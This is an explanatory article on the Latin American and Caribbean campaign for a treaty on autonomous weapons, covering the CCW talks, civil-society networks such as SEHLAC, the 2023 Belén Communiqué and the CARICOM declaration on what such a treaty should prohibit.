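# The Latin American and Caribbean campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

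## How the regional campaign began, up to 2022

Since the 2010s, most governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, together with a regional network of disarmament groups, have pressed for an international treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them using sensor data, without further human intervention. The campaigners want a legally binding instrument, either a new treaty or a protocol to an existing one, rather than a political declaration or code of conduct. Their effort grew out of older campaigns against nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Until 2022 it ran mainly through one UN forum in Geneva, where the region's diplomats submitted several proposals but did not win agreement on any of them.

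### The terms and the forum

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave an early definition of autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Chile and Mexico quoted it in the United Nations working paper *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). Diplomats in Geneva still use a similar definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group keeps the word "lethal", which ten states, five of them Latin American, had objected to in the United Nations working paper *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).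 They argued that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and that a weapon can break international law without killing anyone.

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, direct and be answerable for each use of force. Governments disagree about what it requires. The ten sponsors of the roadmap divided it into judgment, where a person decides about the use of the weapon, and intervention, where a person can supervise the weapon, redirect it or switch it off. They also proposed that a weapon is outside meaningful human control by definition if its operator relies on it to select targets that the system had not identified before activation and to attack them with lethal force. Read strictly, that test would cover nearly every lethal autonomous weapon and leave little for the milder rules that the ten states also wanted. The United States has preferred a looser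 word. At the first UN meeting on the subject, in May 2014, its delegates spoke of "appropriate" human involvement, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), the global coalition of non-governmental organisations working for a treaty.

Most treaty proposals since then have followed a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A weapon whose behaviour no operator can predict, for example, would be prohibited. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could stay lawful if the crew limits where and for how long it operates.

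States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describe the treaty as an umbrella to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. By 2018 it had 125 parties and five protocols, including one on landmines and booby traps and one on blinding lasers. The talks on autonomous weapons began as informal meetings and moved in 2017 to the Group of Governmental Experts. The group adopts its report by consensus and passes it to the yearly meeting of the parties, which also decides by consensus. As Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out, a single country can therefore block an agreement that the majority wants.

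The convention allows states to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agrees, a negotiating conference open to all states follows (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The Latin American proposals of 2018 to 2022 went instead to the expert group, which decides by consensus.

### SEHLAC and the older campaigns

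The main civil-society body in the region is SEHLAC, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean. It dates from 2008, according to *Seguridad Humana en América Latina y el Caribe (SEHLAC)*, its profile in the yearbook of the Union of International Associations. That makes it about four years older than the global campaign against autonomous weapons, which it later joined. The profile gives the network's aim as reducing armed violence through awareness-raising, lobbying and work on public policy. SEHLAC's members have since described their mission in more legal terms, as humanitarian disarmament, which puts the safety of people ahead of the security of states, and the strengthening of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

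The network is a loose group of people and national organisations. Contributors to its 2020 report on autonomous weapons included the Colombian Campaign Against Landmines, Chile's Institute of Political Ecology, the Guatemalan branch of the child-protection group ECPAT, and members in Peru, El Salvador and Mexico. The Argentine member is the Association for Public Policy. Few of these organisations began by working on robots or software. UNLIREC, the UN's regional disarmament centre, notes that Gisela Luján, the contributor from Peru, has founded Perú por el Desarme, a group more directly concerned with these technologies.

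María Pía Devoto, who directs the Argentine association, is a political scientist with a long career in disarmament. In Stop Killer Robots' profile *Maria Pia*, she admitted that she had heard of killer robots from the beginning but did not understand the issue until she became more involved in the campaign. Wanda Muñoz, of Mexico, came to the campaign through work with people disabled by mines. She told the Nobel Women's Initiative that she first worked on implementing the Mine Ban Treaty, then joined the campaign against cluster munitions to secure provisions for their victims, and later joined SEHLAC. María Eugenia Villarreal, the network's regional coordinator, sits on the steering committee of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. SEHLAC is both an ICAN partner and a member of Stop Killer Robots, so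 the same small group of people has carried contacts from one campaign to the next.

The oldest precedent is the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America the first populated region to ban nuclear weapons from its territory and now has 33 parties. Governments made the treaty four decades before SEHLAC existed. It gave the region a reputation for disarmament that campaigners could later press foreign ministries to live up to.

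The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions offered a more practical lesson, that states can negotiate outside the CCW when it fails to produce a treaty. In the 1990s its parties tightened their protocol on landmines but stopped short of a ban, and a group of states then negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the convention. In November 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, in a paper that Human Rights Watch reprinted as *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. The CCW did not produce that treaty, and states concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside it in 2008. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed talks on autonomous weapons in a paper with almost the same title as the 2006 one.

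### Buenos Aires, February 2020

Devoto hosted the second global meeting of Stop Killer Robots at the Cultural Centre of Science in Buenos Aires from 26 to 28 February 2020. The Argentine news site Notife covered the meeting in *Buenos Aires* (2020). Attendees included the 1997 Nobel peace laureate and a programmer who had left Google over the suspected purpose of an AI project. The programme included debates, workshops and a public action in the Plaza de Mayo.

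Devoto asked the region's governments to lead the negotiations. Her model was the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995 before any army had fielded such weapons widely. She considered a stationary South Korean robot that can identify, track and fire at intruders a precursor of the weapons she wanted banned, but not the American drone that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, because a human operator controlled it, even from thousands of kilometres away. She said campaigners did not object to some autonomy in weapons, as long as people kept control of the critical functions. Vanina Martínez, a computer scientist at Argentina's national research council, worried about hacking and programming errors in ordinary software, and dismissed the film scenario in which machines become conscious.

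### The argument about who would be harmed

Later in 2020 the network published its fullest statement of why the region in particular should care about autonomous weapons, *Los riegos de las armas autónomas* ("The risks of autonomous weapons", with *riesgos* misprinted as *riegos*). Muñoz and Mariana Díaz, a Mexican specialist in gender and disability, asked which people such weapons would harm most. They assumed that other countries would develop the weapons and that Latin America would receive them. The region's police forces might buy or copy them. Criminal groups might smuggle them in, as they do guns from the United States, and border patrols might use them against migrants.

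Muñoz and Díaz's central claim is that the damage would fall unevenly. One reason they give is misidentification. A system trained on unrepresentative data, or built around its engineers' idea of a normal person, will make more mistakes about everyone else. They cite an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which commercial face-analysis software erred on about 1% of light-skinned men and 35% of dark-skinned women, and a US study that found up to a hundred times more errors for some groups than for white men. They add that Amazon had just suspended police use of its face recognition, and ask how anyone could put technology unfit for police work in a weapon.

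An autonomous weapon could classify people with disabilities as threats and target them because of how they behave as much as how they look. Someone in a wheelchair or on crutches moves at an unexpected height and speed. A deaf person will not respond to a shouted warning, and a person with an intellectual disability may not be able to follow an order. Muñoz and Díaz extend this reasoning to people whose looks or manner do not fit expectations about men and women, though they acknowledge that researchers have studied this less.

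The argument about indigenous and Afro-descendant communities rests instead on their greater exposure to harm. They already suffer more poverty and violence, and their members would find it harder to obtain medical care or justice after an attack. The paper defines membership of either group by self-identification, not skin colour. Afro-descendants made up 75.5% of Brazil's homicide victims in 2017, and 232 defenders of indigenous territories were murdered in Latin America between 2015 and mid-2019. The argument about women is partly the same. In Mexico, killings of women with firearms in their homes rose by 200% between 2007 and 2018, and the paper predicts that men would hold most of any new weapons.

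The strength of this evidence varies widely. The figures on face software are real measurements, but the MIT experiment tested whether programs could tell men's faces from women's, which is a different task from telling a fighter from a civilian. Weapons that home in on radar signals or the outline of a tank do not use faces at all. The claims about disability are plausible inferences from how such systems learn, but nobody had tested them on a weapon. The homicide statistics show who is vulnerable to violence in general, and applying them to autonomous weapons depends on the forecast that police or gangs will acquire such weapons.

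Muñoz and Díaz respond to the objection that human soldiers and police are prejudiced too. They concede that people make such errors, and that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives. But they argue that a person can weigh a situation and stand trial afterwards, whereas a biased program repeats its mistake on a larger scale with nobody clearly to blame. This last point is probably the strongest part of their case, and it doesn't depend on statistics about faces.

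### From calls for a ban to a draft protocol

Costa Rica and Ecuador were among nine states that first made their views on autonomous weapons known in October 2013, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN*. Pakistan had become the first country to call for a ban that May. Ecuador was the first in Latin America to do so, on 13 May 2014, followed by Cuba on 16 May and Bolivia on 17 April 2015, according to the same organization's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016).

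These three were still the only Latin American states among the nine listed in March 2016. Fourteen months later, the 2017 edition of *Country Views on Killer Robots* listed 19 states, 12 of them Latin American, including Argentina, Chile and Mexico. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* records that Colombia joined them in April 2018. By March 2020, 15 of the 30 states in the 2020 edition of *Country Views on Killer Robots* were from the region. Cuba was the only island state among them and none belonged to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), so the regional campaign up to that point was in practice a Latin American one.

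At the CCW expert group's session of 27 to 31 August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile went beyond calling for a ban and asked the CCW to start negotiating one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their proposal as the seventh working paper for that session. They sought a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, as quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty*. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed both ideas.

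The meeting ran until 1.15 on the Saturday morning and ended with a recommendation to continue discussions. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the request for a mandate as one option among several, and its summary omits "meaningful" from "meaningful human control". It also lists SEHLAC among the organisations present. In November the parties renewed the group's existing mandate and, at Russia's insistence, cut its meeting time for 2019 from ten days to seven.

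The campaign said that a majority of the 88 states at the August meeting wanted negotiations. Boulanin and colleagues counted 28 states on record for a binding instrument, though they noted that the Non-Aligned Movement, a much larger bloc, also favoured one. The difference matters because a state that lets its bloc speak for it may not fight for the same position on its own. Because decisions required consensus, the five opposing states would have blocked negotiations with either level of support.

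After that defeat the proposals became more detailed. Brazil, Chile and Mexico filed a joint paper in June 2021, cited in Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). An informal Group of 10 formed that year with seven Latin American members: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the group wanted a new protocol to prohibit both fully autonomous weapons and antipersonnel autonomous weapons.

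Brazil, Chile and Mexico formally introduced their joint paper to the expert group on 5 August 2021. Chile and Mexico later reworked it, without Brazil, into a set of treaty elements that the UN issued on 8 August 2022. The elements follow the two-tier approach. They would ban autonomous weapons that humans cannot control, that nobody can use in accordance with humanitarian law, or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, they would require a human operator to set limits of space and time, know the situation, supervise constantly, and be able to interrupt the attack. Before a state fielded any such weapon, its lawyers would have to review it and refuse authorisation if they had "less than full certainty" about its performance and effects, a test that few weapons of any kind could pass if reviewers took it literally.

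*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), the first of the regional papers written as treaty articles, came from a wider group of eleven states: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay, with Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The United Nations document is dated 9 August, but the sponsors had already submitted the draft at the July session in Geneva. The Philippine News Agency's report at the time did not name Guatemala, so it may have joined late.

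Article 3 would prohibit states from developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using an autonomous weapon if its functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and its use fails to comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the article requires both conditions, so it would not ban a weapon that no human controls as long as its use is otherwise lawful. The sponsors can hardly have intended this. The text omits the separate ban on antipersonnel systems that the Group of 10 had wanted a year earlier.

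Other articles would require states to keep human control throughout a weapon's life cycle, register and track such systems, and report every year to a conference of the parties. There would be no inspectorate, and states would settle doubts about compliance by consulting one another. The sponsors also included a duty to ensure that weapons do not rely on data sets that "perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". Muñoz and Díaz had raised a similar concern two years before. Chile and Mexico quoted a UN expert's warning that a machine might mistake an assistive device for a threat. It is hard to establish whether SEHLAC supplied either point, since disability and anti-racism advocates elsewhere were making similar arguments.

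### The statement of October 2022

The expert group adopted none of these texts. By the autumn of 2022 Human Rights Watch (2022) was urging states to give up on the CCW and start a separate process modelled on earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties. Austria took a less drastic step in New York on 21 October, when it delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The First Committee is the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which is open to all UN members and decides by vote.

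Fifteen of the 70 states came from the region. The Bahamas was the only CARICOM member. Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Panama did not join, though all four had called for a ban. Panama's absence is odd because it had sponsored the draft protocol that summer. The wording may have put some of them off. The 70 states asked for "internationally agreed rules and limits" without mentioning a treaty, and referred to "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" where the Latin American papers had insisted on meaningful human control. They did recognise that views had converged on the two-tier approach.

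The statement's vaguer language attracted signatures from the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as South Korea and Australia, two of the states that had resisted any new measure in 2018. In *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, the British disarmament group Article 36 considered this breadth of support more significant than the text, which left open both the need for a legal instrument and the choice of forum. Article 36 wanted governments to use meetings outside Geneva over the following year to build confidence in a treaty. The 70 states had already welcomed one such meeting, a regional conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons that Costa Rica was preparing to host. That conference produced the Belén Communiqué in February 2023.

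## The Costa Rica conference and the Belén Communiqué, February 2023

Costa Rica called the region's governments together because the talks in Geneva had stalled, as Zamora Zumbado explains in *La promoción del desarme por Costa Rica* (2025), a thesis on the country's disarmament diplomacy. Costa Rican diplomats had worked in the expert group since 2016. In 2019 they won wording in its mandate that pointed towards a new framework of rules, but no rules followed. The government hoped a regional meeting would revive the debate and help negotiations along, in the CCW or elsewhere, according to Project Ploughshares' announcement of the event, *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

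Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has since relied on international law for its security. Zamora Zumbado describes its approach as niche diplomacy, in which a small state concentrates on a subject where its record gives it authority. Costa Rica had chaired the 2017 negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and two diplomats from that team, Christian Guillermet-Fernández and Maritza Chan, presented the communiqué on autonomous weapons in 2023. The nuclear treaty had grown out of conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. In *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), UNA-UK, a British member of the campaign, compares the Costa Rican meeting to those conferences.

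The government organised the conference with FUNPADEM, the Foundation for Peace and Democracy, a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation. The two had already worked together in 2021, when FUNPADEM launched a national campaign, "For a country free of autonomous weapons", with the ministries of foreign affairs, public security and science. They held the conference on 23 and 24 February in Belén, just outside San José, and the communiqué takes its name from the town.

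### Campaigners and observers

From 20 to 22 February, Stop Killer Robots held its own global meeting in San José, its first since the pandemic began. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) reports that 68 campaigners from 29 countries attended. The theme was digital dehumanisation, the campaign's term for reducing people to data that machines then act on. According to Kantack's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength*, the campaign first sought a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, but by 2023 it also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to regulate all the others.

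Guillermet-Fernández, by then vice-minister for multilateral affairs, told the campaigners at the closing session that "we cannot wait any longer". Costa Rica also let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the governments' conference.

In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a speech for Human Rights Watch, Docherty (2023) argued for both of the campaign's bans, on weapons that target people and on weapons without human control. A weapon that targets people has to recognise them by a profile, such as weight or body heat, and its makers could deliberately add skin colour, or beards as a sign of young men. Docherty said this strips people of their dignity and invites discrimination. Her objection to weapons without human control was mainly legal. An attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military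 advantage, and the law assesses that judgment by what a reasonable commander would have decided at the time. Docherty doubted that anyone could program a machine in advance for every such decision. She added that a machine cannot talk a suspect down, as a police officer can. She also said it would arguably be unfair to convict an operator who could not predict or control what the weapon did.

Only some of these arguments depend on how good the technology is. Docherty accepted that machines might one day tell civilians from fighters, and better software could also weaken several of her other practical points. But the objection from dignity would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake.

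Spoljaric Egger (2023), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked for similar prohibitions in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*. She wanted states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and to restrict the rest. She reminded the delegates that many of their governments had helped stop the CCW from adopting a weaker standard that would have undercut the ban on cluster munitions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke by video.

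Thirteen countries from outside the region sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The list appears in *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Docherty and her colleague Mary Wareham. Nigeria and the Philippines were already allies, having co-sponsored the draft Protocol VI. Russia and the United States had long opposed a treaty, but as observers they could not block the outcome as they could in Geneva.

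### What the governments agreed

The governments opened the communiqué by warning that new technologies present "concrete challenges to international peace and security" and again raise the question of what role people should play in war. They added that nobody can fully assess the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security implications without understanding how autonomy affects meaningful human control.

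The governments based their legal case on the UN Charter, human rights law, international humanitarian law and the Martens clause. The clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after a Russian delegate, provides that where no treaty covers a case, people caught up in war are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It suits the campaign well because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself. The governments wrote that the international community should respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework", which implies that existing law is not enough, though opponents of a treaty generally say it is.

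The governments also declared it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control, to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure that individuals and states answer for what they do. The communiqué refers to the draft Protocol VI, the 70-state statement of October 2022, and the region's status as a Zone of Peace, which its heads of government proclaimed in Havana in 2014.

Four points for action follow, which The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* summarises in order:

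1. The governments would "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems. Its purpose would be to ensure compliance with international law and with ethical perspectives, and to prevent social and humanitarian harm.
2. They would take an active part in working out common positions for those negotiations.
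3. They would strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society and universities.
4. They would keep talking among themselves, with a view to recommendations that they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

The first point is worded cautiously. The governments said they would collaborate in promoting a negotiation, not that they would open one or draft a treaty themselves. But they did ask for both prohibitions and regulations, the two-tier approach, and they made no exception for weapons that do not kill. Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023) reports that Peru's foreign ministry had described its aim at the conference in nearly the same words. The ministry referred to "lethal" systems, however, while the communiqué's call covers "autonomy in weapons systems" generally.

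### What they left open

The governments did not define an autonomous weapon or list the systems that a treaty should ban. UNA-UK took the call for prohibitions to suggest that the region wanted to outlaw weapons that target humans. Docherty and Spoljaric Egger had asked for that, but the call does not go that far, and a government could endorse it and later argue for banning very few weapons. Caribbean states were more specific in their own declaration that September, which named uncontrollable weapons and weapons for use against people as the ones to prohibit (Stop Killer Robots, *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, 2023).

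The communiqué sets no deadline and chooses no venue. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago told the conference they would welcome action in several places, notably the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. But Brazil's ambassador, Flávio Damico, was chairing the Geneva expert group that year and was due to open its next session on 6 March, so a text that gave up on Geneva would have been awkward for him. The phrase "other multilateral fora" let every delegation keep its preference, which is probably one reason so many could agree in two days.

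Campaigners nevertheless valued the phrase. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) concedes that the communiqué has no specific roadmap, but argues that it made political work outside the CCW normal and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat there. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American group, had attended the conference. The institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) went further than Article 36 and described the conference as part of "gradually sidelining" the CCW. Costa Rica's announcement of the conference, however, had named the CCW first among the places where it hoped to see progress.

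### How many states, and how firmly

Most accounts credit the communiqué to 33 states, but this figure is doubtful. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* also gives this figure but names only 29 Latin American and Caribbean participants. The region has 33 independent states, and the list omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

Perhaps those four endorsed the text without sending anyone, or the list is incomplete, or someone mistook the number of countries in the region for the number of supporters. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) and Zamora Zumbado both report that representatives of 33 countries were involved. Docherty and Wareham, who were closer to the event than most, wrote of "over 30" states and "nearly every country" in the region, which suggests fewer than 33. None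 of these accounts explains the gap. It is safest to say that 29 governments are known by name to have taken part, and that between 29 and 33 supported the text.

Even the lower figure was a large advance. Eleven CARICOM members are on the list, while only one, the Bahamas, had joined the October statement. Brazil, Cuba and Panama, which had not joined that statement, came to Costa Rica. If they accepted the communiqué, as the reports imply, the October text was more likely too weak for them than too strong.

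The conference adopted the communiqué at its close on 24 February. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) refers to a "signing", while Human Rights Watch and others say governments endorsed or adopted the text. The difference in wording has no legal effect, because a conference communiqué is a political promise between governments that parliaments do not ratify and that is not legally binding.

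### Voluntary rules or a treaty

Two other texts on military AI had appeared a week earlier, on 16 February. The United States published a draft political declaration, which the State Department described as "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practice for the responsible use of AI in defence. The Netherlands issued a call to action at the end of a conference in The Hague that it had hosted with South Korea. Both texts cover military AI in general, so they have a broader scope than the Belén Communiqué, but they are much less demanding because neither calls for new international law. Both would let states go on developing and acquiring autonomous weapons as long as they comply with existing law, their own procedures and ethical principles.

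Supporters of such texts argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, however autonomous, and that armed forces mainly need good practice in applying it. States can agree guidelines quickly and revise them as the technology changes. Guidelines can also bring in the countries that build the weapons, which might refuse to join a treaty. The Netherlands soon listed 57 countries as supporting the Hague call, after nine years of talks in Geneva had produced no treaty. The Hague call also says that a country which adopts AI too slowly may be at a military disadvantage, although it warns that adopting it without enough testing may cause unintended harm. American officials have long maintained that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians.

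The campaign replied that the two texts offered "vague and incoherent visions" with no clear limits on what states may develop or use. Docherty and Wareham suspected that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to appear to be doing something, and they feared that the texts would encourage more investment in the weapons. They also rejected the premise about existing law, arguing that states wrote it for humans, not machines. In her speech, Docherty argued that a treaty can influence even states and armed groups that never join it by stigmatizing the weapon.

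The landmine treaty, which campaigners usually cite as proof that stigma works, had thousands of survivors to speak for it. In early 2023, by contrast, the UN had documented only one use of autonomous weapons, by Turkish drones in Libya in 2020, according to The Tico Times. Supporters of voluntary rules are also right that a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. But a government could endorse either of the February texts without giving up any weapons, and the United States had not yet indicated which countries would endorse its text.

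The two sides were closer in at least one forum. On 20 February, at an online consultation of the Geneva expert group, the United States proposed organising the coming talks around four themes, two of which were prohibitions and regulations, and said this would accommodate the two-tier approach. Varella (2023), in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*, found it surprising that the American delegation did not mention the US declaration published days before, which does not recognise that any autonomous weapon should be prohibited.

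The Philippines offered a middle position at the conference in Costa Rica. It was open to voluntary norms "only to the extent" that they brought binding rules closer, according to its statement to the meeting, the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. This seems the most sensible way to treat the February texts, though it is hard to apply because nobody can tell in advance whether a voluntary code will lead to a treaty or replace one.

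### How the wording travelled

The communiqué reached Geneva within two weeks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, reprinted it in English and Spanish in its first report of the year on the CCW (Reaching Critical Will, *Work on autonomous weapon systems gets underway in 2023*, 2023). Several speakers, including Wareham (2023) for Human Rights Watch, welcomed it when the expert group met on 6 March.

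The Belén Communiqué won more senior backing on 25 March, when leaders at the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo issued a special communiqué on autonomous weapons. The summit brings together the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America with Spain, Portugal and Andorra. In the text, published by the summit's permanent secretariat, SEGIB, as *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), the leaders said they were echoing the Belén Communiqué and repeated its four points for action almost word for word. They too called for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

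The governments in Costa Rica had wanted to promote "the urgent negotiation" of an instrument. The governments at the summit removed the word "urgent" and gave no reason. Spain and Portugal belong to NATO, several of whose members opposed a treaty or were wary of one, so the softer wording may have been needed to secure their agreement, but there is no direct evidence of that. The summit's text otherwise appears slightly stronger than the Belén text. It names human rights law in the call for negotiations, where the Belén text names only humanitarian law. It also extends accountability to non-state armed groups and mentions the human rights of victims.

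At the summit, heads of state and government took on the commitment that the region's delegates had made earlier, and European countries joined the call. The summit did not include the English-speaking Caribbean countries, which do not belong to the Ibero-American group.

Costa Rica also promoted the communiqué at the Organization of American States, whose Permanent Council held a session on the subject. Later in 2023, the Central American Parliament, a regional advisory assembly that Costa Rica has never joined, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's regional director for the Americas mentioned the resolution that September. *Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023) listed it with the Belén Communiqué and two other regional texts as a sign of commitment and leadership, but did not describe its contents. The resolution is therefore evidence that the region's parliamentarians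 had considered the subject, but not that they had endorsed any particular ban.

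## The Caribbean declaration of September 2023 and national campaigns since

Only four of CARICOM's 15 members belonged to the CCW in 2023, so most of the Caribbean governments that went to Costa Rica that February had no vote in Geneva. In July CARICOM IMPACS, the community's agency for crime and security, held a two-day workshop in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, to encourage more members to join. The UN's disarmament office helped run it and the European Union sponsored it, according to the news site CaribMagPlus (2023).

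Michael Jones, the agency's executive director, said that since 2014 only one Caribbean party to the convention, and apparently one observer state, had attended its talks on autonomous weapons. "Hence, our voices are not heard, our views are not considered," he told delegates (Jamaica Observer, 2023).

Delegates at the workshop also wanted CARICOM to develop a common position, and they recommended that its heads of government adopt a declaration, according to Stabroek News' *Trinidad AG takes recommendations on ‘killer robots’ to Cabinet* (2023). Reginald Armour, Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, said he would ask his own Cabinet for a law to regulate the weapons, though he warned that Cabinet might refuse.

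### The Port of Spain conference

IMPACS and Armour's office held a larger conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023, with Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that works for peace. According to CARICOM, government representatives attended, along with the Caribbean Court of Justice, the regional public health agency and the ICRC. Maritza Chan, one of the Costa Rican diplomats who had presented the Belén Communiqué, spoke at the opening. On the second day the governments adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems.

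Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm, dates the declaration to September 2023 in its summary of CARICOM's submission to the UN Secretary-General (*Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). Some accounts date the declaration to 2024, perhaps because CARICOM sent it to the Secretary-General that year.

It is less clear how many governments supported the declaration. According to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots*, 15 Caribbean states endorsed it. CARICOM has 15 full members, but one of them, Montserrat, is a British territory, and CARICOM speaks for 14 states at the UN (for example, Wallace 2023, *First Committee General Debate*). The figure is probably CARICOM's membership rather than a count of the governments present, since CARICOM's announcement does not list them. The text was adopted by ministers, ambassadors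 and officials, not heads of government, so the delegates were also more junior than the July workshop had wanted.

The delegations did not sound equally convinced. Belize wanted talks on a treaty to prohibit the weapons, while Barbados acknowledged that they could bring "significant military advantage" before raising its ethical and practical concerns. *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023) reports both statements. The article comes from a media project that Soka Gakkai co-sponsored, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the doubts.

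The outside organisations probably influenced the declaration's wording. *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons* records that Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai International spoke on 6 September in a session on "intersectional perspectives". The declaration, adopted the same day, asks states to take "an intersectional approach" to discrimination and uses the campaign's term digital dehumanisation. Sophie Orr of the ICRC asked the conference for two prohibitions, and the governments adopted very similar ones.

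### What the governments would prohibit

The governments undertook to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a legally binding instrument. This is, if anything, a looser promise than the one in the Belén Communiqué, although CARICOM's announcement also quotes a call for the "urgent pursuit" of a treaty. The governments were much more specific about what the treaty should contain. According to Stop Killer Robots, they want it to prohibit two classes of weapon:

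- "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems that can use force without meaningful human control
- systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons"

They would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The governments that met in Costa Rica had not named any weapons to ban. CARICOM's members could more easily be specific because none of them builds such weapons. Brazil, which has an arms industry, had more reason to avoid specific commitments.

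Because it includes the words "or employed", the Caribbean wording would cover an autonomous drone that an army bought to destroy radar stations but someone later used to hunt people. A ban based only on design would not. It is less clear how the wording applies to vehicles with people inside. Orr wanted to ban weapons that target humans directly but permit, under strict limits, those used against tanks or military aircraft where no civilians are present. A tank has a crew, so a literal reading of "force against persons" could ban much of what the ICRC would only regulate. The governments probably meant the narrower ban, but negotiators would have to settle the point.

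### Criminals, police and the choice of forum

The governments also wanted a treaty to address the risk that autonomous weapons will reach "non-state actors, including criminals and terrorist groups", and the challenges the weapons pose to "law enforcement and border security". None of the four points for action in the Belén Communiqué mentions criminals, police or borders. CARICOM explained the difference by saying that war and humanitarian law had dominated the international debate, while its members were more concerned with domestic security. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, so it would not cover much of what concerns a government whose main problem is gang violence, even if that government joined.

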